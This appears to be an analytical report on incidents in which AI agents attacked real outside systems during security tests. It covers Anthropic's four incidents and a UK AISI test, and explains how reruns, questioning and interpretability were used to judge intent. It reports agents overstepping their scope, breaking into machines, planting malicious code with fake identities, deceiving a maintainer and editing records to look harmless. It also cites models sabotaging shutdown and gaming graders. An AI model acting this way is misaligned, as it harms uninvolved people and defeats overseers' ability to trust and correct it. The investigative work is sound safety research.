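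The prompt didn't state which machines were in scope, which makes intent even harder to judge. If it had listed them, a reviewer could have compared each address in the log with the list. Opus 4.7 had no explicit boundary to break, so the reviewer has to argue about what a sensible reader would have inferred from the task. Anthropic suggested in July that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in and out of scope.

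### The early Opus 4.6 that tried to give up

The oldest incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, a version saved partway through training. The model accidentally broke its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It realised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to abort it with a command, which failed. The model tried to give up seven more times during the rest of the run.

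In between, it tried other permitted ways of reaching the target, then explored further and found the same route to the internet that the research model would later use. It entered an outside party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

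The model tried to abort the run eight times, which an agent determined to win by any means would be unlikely to do. These attempts are therefore better evidence about its motive than anything it wrote, and a reviewer can find them in a bare list of commands. But they don't explain the break-in, since the model could have left other people's machines alone even if it could not end the run.

In its reasoning, the model never described its surroundings as simulated, and in 87% of the passages it treated its targets as exercise machines. It never asked whether it had permission. In about 1% of passages, it considered that the machines might belong to somebody else, including one at action 904 where it thought they were probably not part of its challenge. By action 1,271 it had noticed that a group of machines had all started at the same time and inferred that the exercise had just set them up.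 It continued the attack without resolving its doubt about who owned the machines.

The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own testing software. The transcript contains the failures but not their cause, so a reviewer might think the model had mistyped the command or that the organisers wanted it to continue. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to abort, but its assessment of the run is only preliminary.

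### Why the verdict changed

In July Anthropic judged that the first three incidents had more to do with faulty operations and a faulty harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) than with misaligned models. The prompts had given the models false information about their surroundings, and the task was to attack. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target was not a clear sign that something was wrong. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

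Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and published its account on 30 July. It stated as fact what the models believed. For example, it reported that Claude "believed" the registry was part of the simulation, on the basis that Claude had written so. But the account also included the passage in which Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, so some of the evidence for a harsher reading was available from the start.

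By the end of August, Anthropic no longer thought operational faults fully explained the intrusions. It named two further problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. The September assessment called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It drew on a fuller reading of the transcripts, reruns with altered evidence, and measurements of the models' internal activity. It found that separate copies of Mythos 5, given the same tool results without the history, usually recognised that the system was real.

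Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". But the company still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The network fault remains part of the explanation, and Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened in properly sealed environments. But it no longer infers from the bad set-up that the models acted reasonably. A false statement in the prompt can explain why a model first assumed it was in a simulation, but that excuse weakens with each new piece of contrary evidence, especially if the model never checked.

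"Recklessness" also covers different states of mind. Anthropic uses the word for a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm, whether or not the model is aware of the danger, while the Model Penal Code requires awareness. Mythos 5 wrote the danger down before dismissing it, and the early Opus 4.6 raised it briefly. Opus 4.7 knew it was handling real people's data but thought somebody had arranged this. A reviewer applying the Code would need to make a separate finding for each model.

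Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models and tests were at fault. Only the Mythos 5 transcript is public. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

### The transcripts that the first search missed

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which, as far as Anthropic knew, Claude could have reached the internet. Sorting the transcripts by hand would have taken longer than Anthropic wanted, so it used an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the early Opus 4.6 run. Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

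The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, as well as transcripts from many tests unrelated to security, from training environments, and from subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

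In July, Anthropic had the transcript it needed but failed to find it, because it had no reliable way to pick out every run with a working internet connection. A log of outgoing traffic, labelled by run, would have identified those runs without anyone having to interpret what a model wrote. The missing run was about seven months old when it was found, so a company that deleted transcripts after six months would have reported three incidents and had no way to discover the fourth.

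The wider search could also miss intrusions. Its first stage depended on traces of internet use in the transcripts, so it could miss a run whose traffic left no trace there, such as one in which the agent started a program that connected later. Its second stage depended on Claude's reading, and one of Anthropic's monitors had accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated. The company also could not rely on victims to report intrusions, since the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed them.

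### Three questions about each run

Whether a run was a mistake or something worse depends largely on three questions: did the model believe the target was real, did it believe it was authorised, and could it stop? A model that cannot end its task may still be able to leave a particular system alone, which also counts as stopping. The table gives the best answers that the transcripts and outside facts support. For Opus 4.7, it describes the run that Anthropic studied most closely.

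| Model | Did it believe the target was real? | Did it believe it was authorised? | Could it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It wrote that the internet was simulated, after briefly suspecting otherwise. Anthropic doubts that this was entirely sincere. | Apparently, but only on the assumption of a simulation. It wrote that the same act on the real registry would be wrong. | It could have dropped the plan when it saw the danger. It continued until the session timed out. |
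| Internal research model | No, for most of the run. It tested the question, reached the wrong answer and corrected it at action 1,238. | Yes, while it took the machines for other competitors' targets. | It had no command for ending the task, but it did stop attacking the company. |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes. It called the website and its users real. | It assumed so from the shared name and the open connection, and did not check. | It could have left the company alone. It continued until the server stopped responding. |
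| Early Opus 4.6 | It treated the machines as part of the exercise, with a few passing doubts. | It seems to have assumed so. Its reasoning never raised the question. | It could not end the task, because the abort command was broken. It could have left the outside machine alone. |

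## Testing an agent's stated reasons by questioning and rerunning it

Whether Mythos 5 made an honest mistake depends partly on whether it believed what it wrote about the internet being simulated. Its transcript can't settle this, because a model may leave out part of its reasoning or make up a justification for something it was going to do anyway. But a developer that kept the transcript and the model can restart the run from any point and experiment.

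In its experiments, Anthropic showed the evidence to fresh copies of the model, interrupted the run with questions, restarted the model from edited transcripts, and examined activity inside the network. Other language models sorted most of the results, which were too numerous for people to check in full. The company therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

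### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

The researchers gave each tool result from the Mythos 5 run, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% that way.

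Part of this gap arises because the question required the copies to give an opinion, whereas 27% of the time during the run, the model did not address whether the results were real in its reasoning. But even where it did take a position, it treated only about 1.5% of the results as real. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs of the real internet, but something in the context of the run led it to interpret them differently.

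That inference could have been reasonable. The copies had not seen the false statement in the prompt, or the earlier results that the model took for signs of fakery. An agent with good reason to think it is in a convincing replica should expect realistic web pages, so each page should change its belief only slightly, though the effect of hundreds should add up. Giving a fresh copy the prompt and all the tool results, but none of the agent's reasoning, would help show how much of the gap the false statement explains.

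The research model had a smaller gap. Its copies judged 66% of the evidence from its long deliberation to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The two models aren't strictly comparable, because the research model was investigating the question then and Mythos 5 hardly ever did. In 75% of Anthropic's reruns of the deliberation, the research model concluded that the internet was simulated, so its original conclusion was typical.

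### Interrupting the run with a question

The researchers also cut off the transcripts at chosen points, added a message from a human, and collected the model's answers. This doesn't alter the original run, and the copy that answers has the same context the agent had at that point.

Mythos 5's answers about whether its actions might affect real systems depended on when in the run it was asked. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero after the first compaction, around action 870, and was still near zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the second compaction, around action 1,690.

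The 88% is the most incriminating of these figures because it suggests that the model could recognize the danger when it chose its plan, at least if somebody raised it. The jump at the second compaction is a reason for caution. Compaction changes only the text in the model's context, so a model's stated beliefs can depend on what a summary happened to keep.

Asking "What's going on?" also often drew a different answer than asking a pointed question about the real internet. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm slightly less often just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%), which is weak evidence of rationalisation. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model withholds concerns when talking to people. But promising privacy also implies that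 there is something to confess, which might itself produce more confessions. Asking the same private question during harmless exercises would help distinguish these explanations.

Mythos 5 also contradicted itself when questioned. When it conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of a belief. They might mean that the model had no settled belief. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

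Opus 4.7 gave consistent answers about the facts but not about whether it had permission. In 89% of answers it agreed that its target was a real company, and in 75% it claimed to have authorisation. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system (the live service its customers use). Every time, the model conceded that the authorisation did not cover such a system, including once when it had just put the probability that it was authorised at 95%.

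That is a leading question, and a model that tends to agree might concede regardless of what it had thought before. But the model needed no new facts to answer it, so a reviewer can conclude that Opus 4.7 had the information to see the problem and hadn't considered it, though not that it knew all along. Asked a more open question, which gives a better idea of its assumptions, it put the probability on average at 47% that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that the system was built for the exercise, and 25% that the company was unrelated. If it held a similar view during the run, it was accepting a one-in-four chance of attacking an unrelated company, which looks more like recklessness than an innocent mistake.

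The researchers told the research model that it had accepted evidence of a simulation and explained away evidence of reality, and asked if this was biased. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% it went on to conclude that the environment was real. Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers about its own run, so models don't agree with every accusation.

Admissions like these are a poor guide to what a model will do next. When the researchers asked the research model whether it would go ahead if it were certain its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those, it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing its plans. The answer and the action are consistent if the model sincerely believed in the simulation, but a promise to stop in a hypothetical case still offers little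 protection.

The early Opus 4.6 always claimed authorisation. It never answered that its targets most likely belonged to an unrelated party.

### Editing the transcript and rerunning

Resampling tests what a model does, whereas asking it more questions only produces more statements. The researchers changed something in the transcript, restarted the model from that point many times, and counted how often it still took the harmful action. In reruns longer than one step, another Claude model simulated the tool results. The table gives the main results.

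| Model and moment | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs that the internet was real, such as certificate details | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%, as before. |
| Mythos 5, as above | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. |
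| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | Added a registration record showing a business several years old | It engaged with the site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. |
| Opus 4.7, as above | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | It engaged in 23%, almost always only to read. |
| Opus 4.7, as above | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | It never engaged. |
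| Research model, on recognising the company | Replaced the company's name with a fictional one | It never backed off, compared with 5.5% of reruns before. |
| Research model, as above | Started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | It always backed off. |

The clearest result comes from Opus 4.7, which had written that the company was real and part of the exercise. In reruns, more proof that the company was real made no difference, but signs that the model lacked permission stopped most of the activity. Its conduct depended on its stated belief, which supports reading the intrusion as a mistake about permission. The model made little effort to avoid that mistake, since it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

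Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. If it went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence against the simulation should have made it more hesitant. Adding such evidence in reruns changed what it wrote but had little effect on its actions. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

One explanation is that the model's belief about whether the system was real didn't affect its actions. Another is that the edits made it mention that the system might be real without taking that possibility seriously. When the researchers asked it after these edits whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers acknowledging that they might rose only from 10% to 17%, with wide and overlapping margins of error. So the added evidence may not have changed its view enough for a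 fair test.

Mythos 5 stopped its original plan once it read a plain statement that the host was real. An agent that wanted to harm outsiders would have had no reason to stop, so this counts against deliberate subversion. It fits an agent that continues as long as it can find any reason to doubt that the host is real, which is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness. But the inserted line also specified that the host was not an emulated service or a replica, which network software would rarely announce, so Mythos 5 might have taken it as a message from the organisers.

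The researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when it had taken one turn after the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The other two models showed the same pattern. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

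Compaction can't explain this, because the reminder was still in the context. An agent can give a rule less and less weight as it works, even while the rule remains in its context. In the refund case, a saved prompt containing the ban would show that the agent had access to it at 16:47, but not how much the ban, issued several hours earlier, still influenced the agent.

The 5.5% figure for the research model covers reruns of up to ten actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need roughly 400 actions to have a 90% chance of stopping. If its decisions are closely related to one another, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, a single transcript shows only one of several things the model might have done. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*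 (2026) examines unsanctioned actions that Mythos 5 took in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test.

Two other edits suggest why the research model kept going. When it saw only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the targets, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. When the instructions gave it a command for ending an impossible task and promised no penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When it got the same offer after deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The lack of a way to end the task explains much of the search, but less of what the model did once it had built up a theory about whether the internet was real.

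The method limits all of these findings, because the invented tool results may have been unrealistic and a restarted model inherits whatever it had already done in the run. Even starting the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence raised its rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so a reviewer needs to compare an edit with a neutral edit as well as with the untouched transcript.

Rebuilding the scenario from scratch avoids the inherited history. Anthropic did this with a simulated internet, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, it treated the infrastructure, or the people it met, as fake. But in a simulation that belief is correct, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether the model would have done the same to targets it thought were real.

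### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is representing from its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools for this: a natural language autoencoder, which generates a paragraph describing an activation, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a given word. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain fabricated details and the lens only scores single words, so Anthropic gives more weight to results where the two agree.

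For Mythos 5 they agreed to some extent. Where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar passages. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was one. These findings suggest unspoken uncertainty. To judge the 44 cases, a reviewer would need to know how often the autoencoder's descriptions indicate a real environment when the environment is simulated.

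The researchers also looked for rationalisation in 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions may simply summarise the text rather than reveal rationalisation, because the model was arguing that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued afterwards.

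For the research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then continued the task. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped, but that comparison may involve few cases. The model rejected attacking a real target and then did not continue in only 15 answers to this question. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no signal about half the time. Anthropic treats all of this evidence as weak, and it adds little to what the reruns already suggest.

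### Finding causes in other agents

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that closer study of alarming behaviour, which it calls "model forensics", has mostly turned up benign explanations. In one example, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working, which looked like a drive to survive.

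In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reran a version of this experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro with different instructions. In the original set-up, the model accepted shutdown immediately in only 7% of runs, though this measure counted even a look around the file system as a failure. An instruction to allow the shutdown raised the figure to 84%. Adding that this instruction took priority over everything else, including the maths, raised it to 100% of 1,000 runs. The figure stayed at 100% when the team added that a newer model would replace this one, which should have lowered it if the model was trying to preserve itself. The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task instead of during it.

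The team concluded that the model had been unsure which of two instructions mattered more. That explains the results well, but an explicit order can outweigh a motive without removing it, so a weaker preference for survival remains possible. The result also depends on how the instruction is worded and where it appears. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that in Palisade's own experiments, clearer instructions reduced resistance but often failed to end it in OpenAI's models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Researchers from both groups agree that a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour.

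Reruns can also locate the step at which a run turns towards cheating. Researchers had OpenAI's o3 and other models play tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong program. A model could win by paying points for hints or by tampering with the game. The companies' interfaces did not allow restarts in the middle of a model's output, so the researchers restarted before and after whole actions, which they called action branches. They measured the effect of an action A_i as

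```
E[ m | x, A_0, …, A_i ]  −  E[ m | x, A_0, …, A_(i−1) ]
```

Here m is the outcome being counted, such as whether the model took a hint instead of cheating, x is the prompt, and E is the average over reruns. The largest effect came from o3's early attempt to read the opposing program's code. The attempt failed and revealed nothing, but o3 was more likely to cheat afterwards. In a run that ended with a hint, the share of reruns choosing hints over cheating rose from about 50% to about 80% as o3 turned to its practice game instead.

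These figures are rough because the researchers used only 20 reruns at each point, so chance could easily produce a difference of 15 percentage points. They also applied the test to only four o3 runs, and they found no clear turning point for GPT-5. The method identified a failed attempt to read code as a cause of cheating, but the researchers don't know why it would have that effect, so the motive remains unknown.

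The same researchers found that both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more often after losing a practice game than after winning one. But when they only told o3 how a practice game had gone, the result made little difference. Adding a fact to an agent's transcript may therefore influence the agent less than if it had discovered that fact through its own actions.

A capable model may also disbelieve a line inserted into its prompt, or recognise it as a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed a model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents. They wanted to know whether it would follow its grader, the program that scores its work in training, rather than its users or developers.

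Teaching a model that graders like a certain style of code was not enough, because it might infer that users like that style too. They therefore trained two copies on opposite worlds. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other the preferences are swapped. The measure is

```
R(G_f, D_¬f)  −  R(G_¬f, D_f)
```

where R is how often the model does f, G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the developer prefers the opposite.

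In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so its honesty depended less on what it thought would earn reward.

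This is close to the reward-hacking motive in the refund case. But the method measures a model's general tendency, so it can help a reviewer choose starting probabilities but can't establish why the agent made that edit. Højmark and colleagues also note that the extra training may change more than the intended belief, and that finding no difference may only mean the model didn't adopt the belief from the documents. Most of their tasks were short, and models recalled the new beliefs less reliably in complex ones.

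### What a rerun needs from the record

All of these experiments need more than a list of commands. Each item in the table changed a result, or the researchers had to replace it.

| What to save | Why a rerun depends on it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each turn, including the order and source of every message | The scope reminder had less than half its effect after three turns, and moving an instruction to the system prompt changed how often models obeyed it. |
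| Every compaction summary and the text it replaced | Mythos 5's stated beliefs jumped after a compaction. |
| Tool results in full | Fresh copies can't judge evidence that nobody kept, and changing one company's name changed what the research model did. |
| The model version, in a form that somebody can still run | Restarted just before the research model attacked its target's neighbours, that model almost always went ahead. Opus 4.6 held back in about 85% of reruns. |
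| Sampling settings, such as how much randomness the model used in choosing words | Every result is a share of random reruns, and different settings can produce a different share. |
| A copy of the environment that somebody can restore | Without one, another model has to invent the tool results. |

The context includes the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic edited a sentence of the research model's reasoning, but a reviewer working from a Codex history could not do the same with the full reasoning, because part of it is encrypted.

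Some environments cannot be restored. The servers the models broke into belong to other people, so nobody should repeat the attacks on them. Saved network traffic is the best substitute, but it covers only what the agent did the first time. If a rerun takes a different step, somebody has to supply a response that isn't in the record.

A reviewer outside the company also needs access to the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and see complete transcripts or environments. Anyone can read the public Mythos 5 transcript and give its tool results to another model, but rerunning it would require Mythos 5 itself with the same safeguards switched off. When Anthropic tested the filters on its released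 models against these transcripts, the filters flagged them within the first 7,000 tokens, long before anything of interest had happened.

The refund edit would be much easier to rerun. Its environment is a folder of code, which the shop could restore to its state at 16:46 if it had kept a copy. If it had saved the other items too, it could run the agent 50 times with the ban repeated, 50 times with the offer to accept a failing test, and 50 times with a neutral message, then count how often the agent edited the test in each set. A rate near one half would still be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

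## Two reviews of the UK AI Security Institute's incident

In late July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Two teams later examined the model's transcripts. The test consisted of capture-the-flag exercises on simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

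Most of the actions belonged to one long attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network obtained software from GitHub, a site that hosts such projects, and looked for a related project. It chose one belonging to a developer who had no connection to the test. It submitted a change containing hidden malicious code, emailed the maintainer (the person who approves changes) urging approval, and used fake identities to add pressure.

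An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", made a show of correcting it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and the run ended when the model reached its token limit. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Where each fact came from

On the morning of 28 July, network monitoring alerted the Institute's security team to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team could tell from the traffic that something was wrong, but not what the agent was doing or why. Staff opened the transcript, found the malicious code change, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened.

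The transcript showed Mythos 5's reasoning, in which it described the people it was targeting as "personas" and considered taking a new identity after the challenge to its code. The project's public page, where that challenge took place, showed the other side of the exchange. The agent edited its earlier activity on that page to make it look harmless. A reviewer who saw only the edited page could have mistaken the agent for a clumsy contributor, so the order of the edits matters as much as the final text.

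Some relevant facts were in other runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used what that agent had left. Someone reading only a later run would not know where those accounts came from.

The written reasoning could also mislead reviewers. Model providers often release a summary of the reasoning, written by a second model, in place of the full text. In the Institute's October review, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found refusals to continue with the task in the summaries of 15% to 45% of replayed runs, depending on the model, and one in the original incident. They think the summarising model was refusing, not the agent. A reviewer who missed this could conclude that Mythos 5 had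 recognised the task as wrong, refused it, and then carried on, which would look like strong evidence of bad intent.

After the incident, UK AISI searched its older records for similar conduct. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing almost four million messages.

### Lying to the maintainer and lying to the testers

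Mythos 5 clearly set out to deceive the maintainer, because its plan depended on somebody approving code that no informed person would approve. But deliberate subversion means working against the people the agent serves. Mythos 5 was serving the testers, and the maintainer it lied to was a stranger. The refund agent, by contrast, lied to its own user about a typing error.

Deceiving a target is a normal technique in security exercises, so an agent that thought the maintainer was a scripted character would be about as likely to use fake identities as one that knew the maintainer was real and didn't care. The deception alone therefore barely helps a reviewer decide what the agent believed. It does show that the agent expected the maintainer to refuse if told the truth.

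The agent used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions, though the traffic can look like an attempt to hide from the testers. Better evidence of an intent to deceive UK AISI would be a false report to its staff, tampering with its logs, or reasoning about what the staff might notice. The Institute reported that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems. XenoSpectrum, however, reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the password of "the evaluation computer" in six of its other eight runs with unsanctioned action. That sounds closer to working against the testers, though the computer may have been part of the exercise.

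The concealment is still a reason to put less trust in the agent's account of its own motives, because an agent that can invent an innocent explanation for one human reviewer could do so for another. The outside developer's warning also gave Mythos 5 new evidence that it was on the real GitHub, where a stranger is more likely to notice an attack and object than in a staged exercise. Continuing after that warning supports a finding of recklessness better than the fake identities do.

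### What the test allowed

UK AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the attack. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, so reaching GitHub was not a violation. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people or use the internet against outsiders, because the Institute had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.

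The standing instructions, which Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce, also told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed. They described tools for running code and submitting an answer but none for reporting that the challenge was impossible. Unlike the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents, they did not tell the agent that it lacked internet access, so Mythos 5 had less excuse this time for thinking that a GitHub user was part of the test.

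Some prompts contained a more serious error. They put a network off limits even though the intended solution went through it, so an agent could reasonably conclude that no permitted solution existed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it received these instructions, a separate count from the 10 runs that involved action on the internet. An agent that assumed the ban was the organisers' mistake would have been right. But the result suggests that an explicit ban on attacking outsiders might not have stopped Mythos 5, which weakens the excuse that it had no such ban.

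The error does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since they also went out of bounds in some runs that had the correct instructions. To judge how much the error mattered, a reviewer needs the exact prompt for each run and a record of what the organisers knew about whether the challenge was solvable.

### Giving Mythos 5 the facts

If the attack was a mistake about who the maintainer was, correct information should have prevented it. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and compacted it with the same process the test had used. The summary described real people as "personas" and parts of the real world as simulated, so the researchers replaced that language with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that nothing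 in the target network used the project's software, and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

Starting from each edited summary, they let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the tool results, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

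After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications. Preparing an attack counts as continuing it here, so not every run reached the maintainer.

This improves on Anthropic's experiment with the package registry, where the added evidence hardly changed the model's answers. Here it changed the model's answers but not its actions. An agent that would have stopped if it had understood the facts should have stopped in at least some of these runs, so the result is strong evidence that the attack wasn't an honest mistake.

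However, the edited summary gave the model mixed signals, because its ranked list of next steps still included the malicious code change. A model that resumes from its own notes may follow the plan in them without weighing the facts listed above it, whereas a direct question makes it weigh those facts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have the training details needed to test this.

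They also added a final section, headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they told the model that the maintainers were real and ordered it to leave them alone and undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The order therefore worked much better than the 16 facts had, even though one of those facts was that the maintainers were out of scope. Opus 4.7 had shown the same pattern in Anthropic's reruns.

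Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

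A correct answer to a question shows that the model could work out the danger, but not that it was considering the danger when it attacked. Depending on the model, the full reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. Those that did are the best evidence of recklessness in the Model Penal Code's sense. In one, Mythos 5 warned itself to be careful because it was on public GitHub, called the set-up "presumably staged", and noted in the same sentence that another user in the discussion was real. In a run with no such passage, a finding of negligence would be easier to defend than one of recklessness.

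### How Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was fake

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. Mythos 5 used the most. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or planted bait, although human programmers who use Claude commonly keep such a file.

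Other arguments were circular. In 34% of answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that the organisers must control the maintainer because an exercise must be solvable. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 21%, it cited the project's match with the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12%, it took the year 2026 as a sign of fakery, as it had during the attack on the package registry.

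All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, their term for the biased reasoning that Anthropic had described. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

One scenario can't fully establish the motive. The maintainer was real, so any model that concluded otherwise was bound to have poor arguments, and a model that habitually suspects simulations would produce the same list. A scenario where the maintainer was staged, but admitting it would block the task, would distinguish between the two explanations.

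A further experiment makes the motivated explanation more likely. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of its attack, using the summary with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on and the model invested more in it, the model more often said the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid arguments. The new tool results did not justify this change. Opus 5, which read them without Mythos 5's reasoning, judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, favoured a link in one, and were neutral in six.

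### Anthropic's review and the newer models

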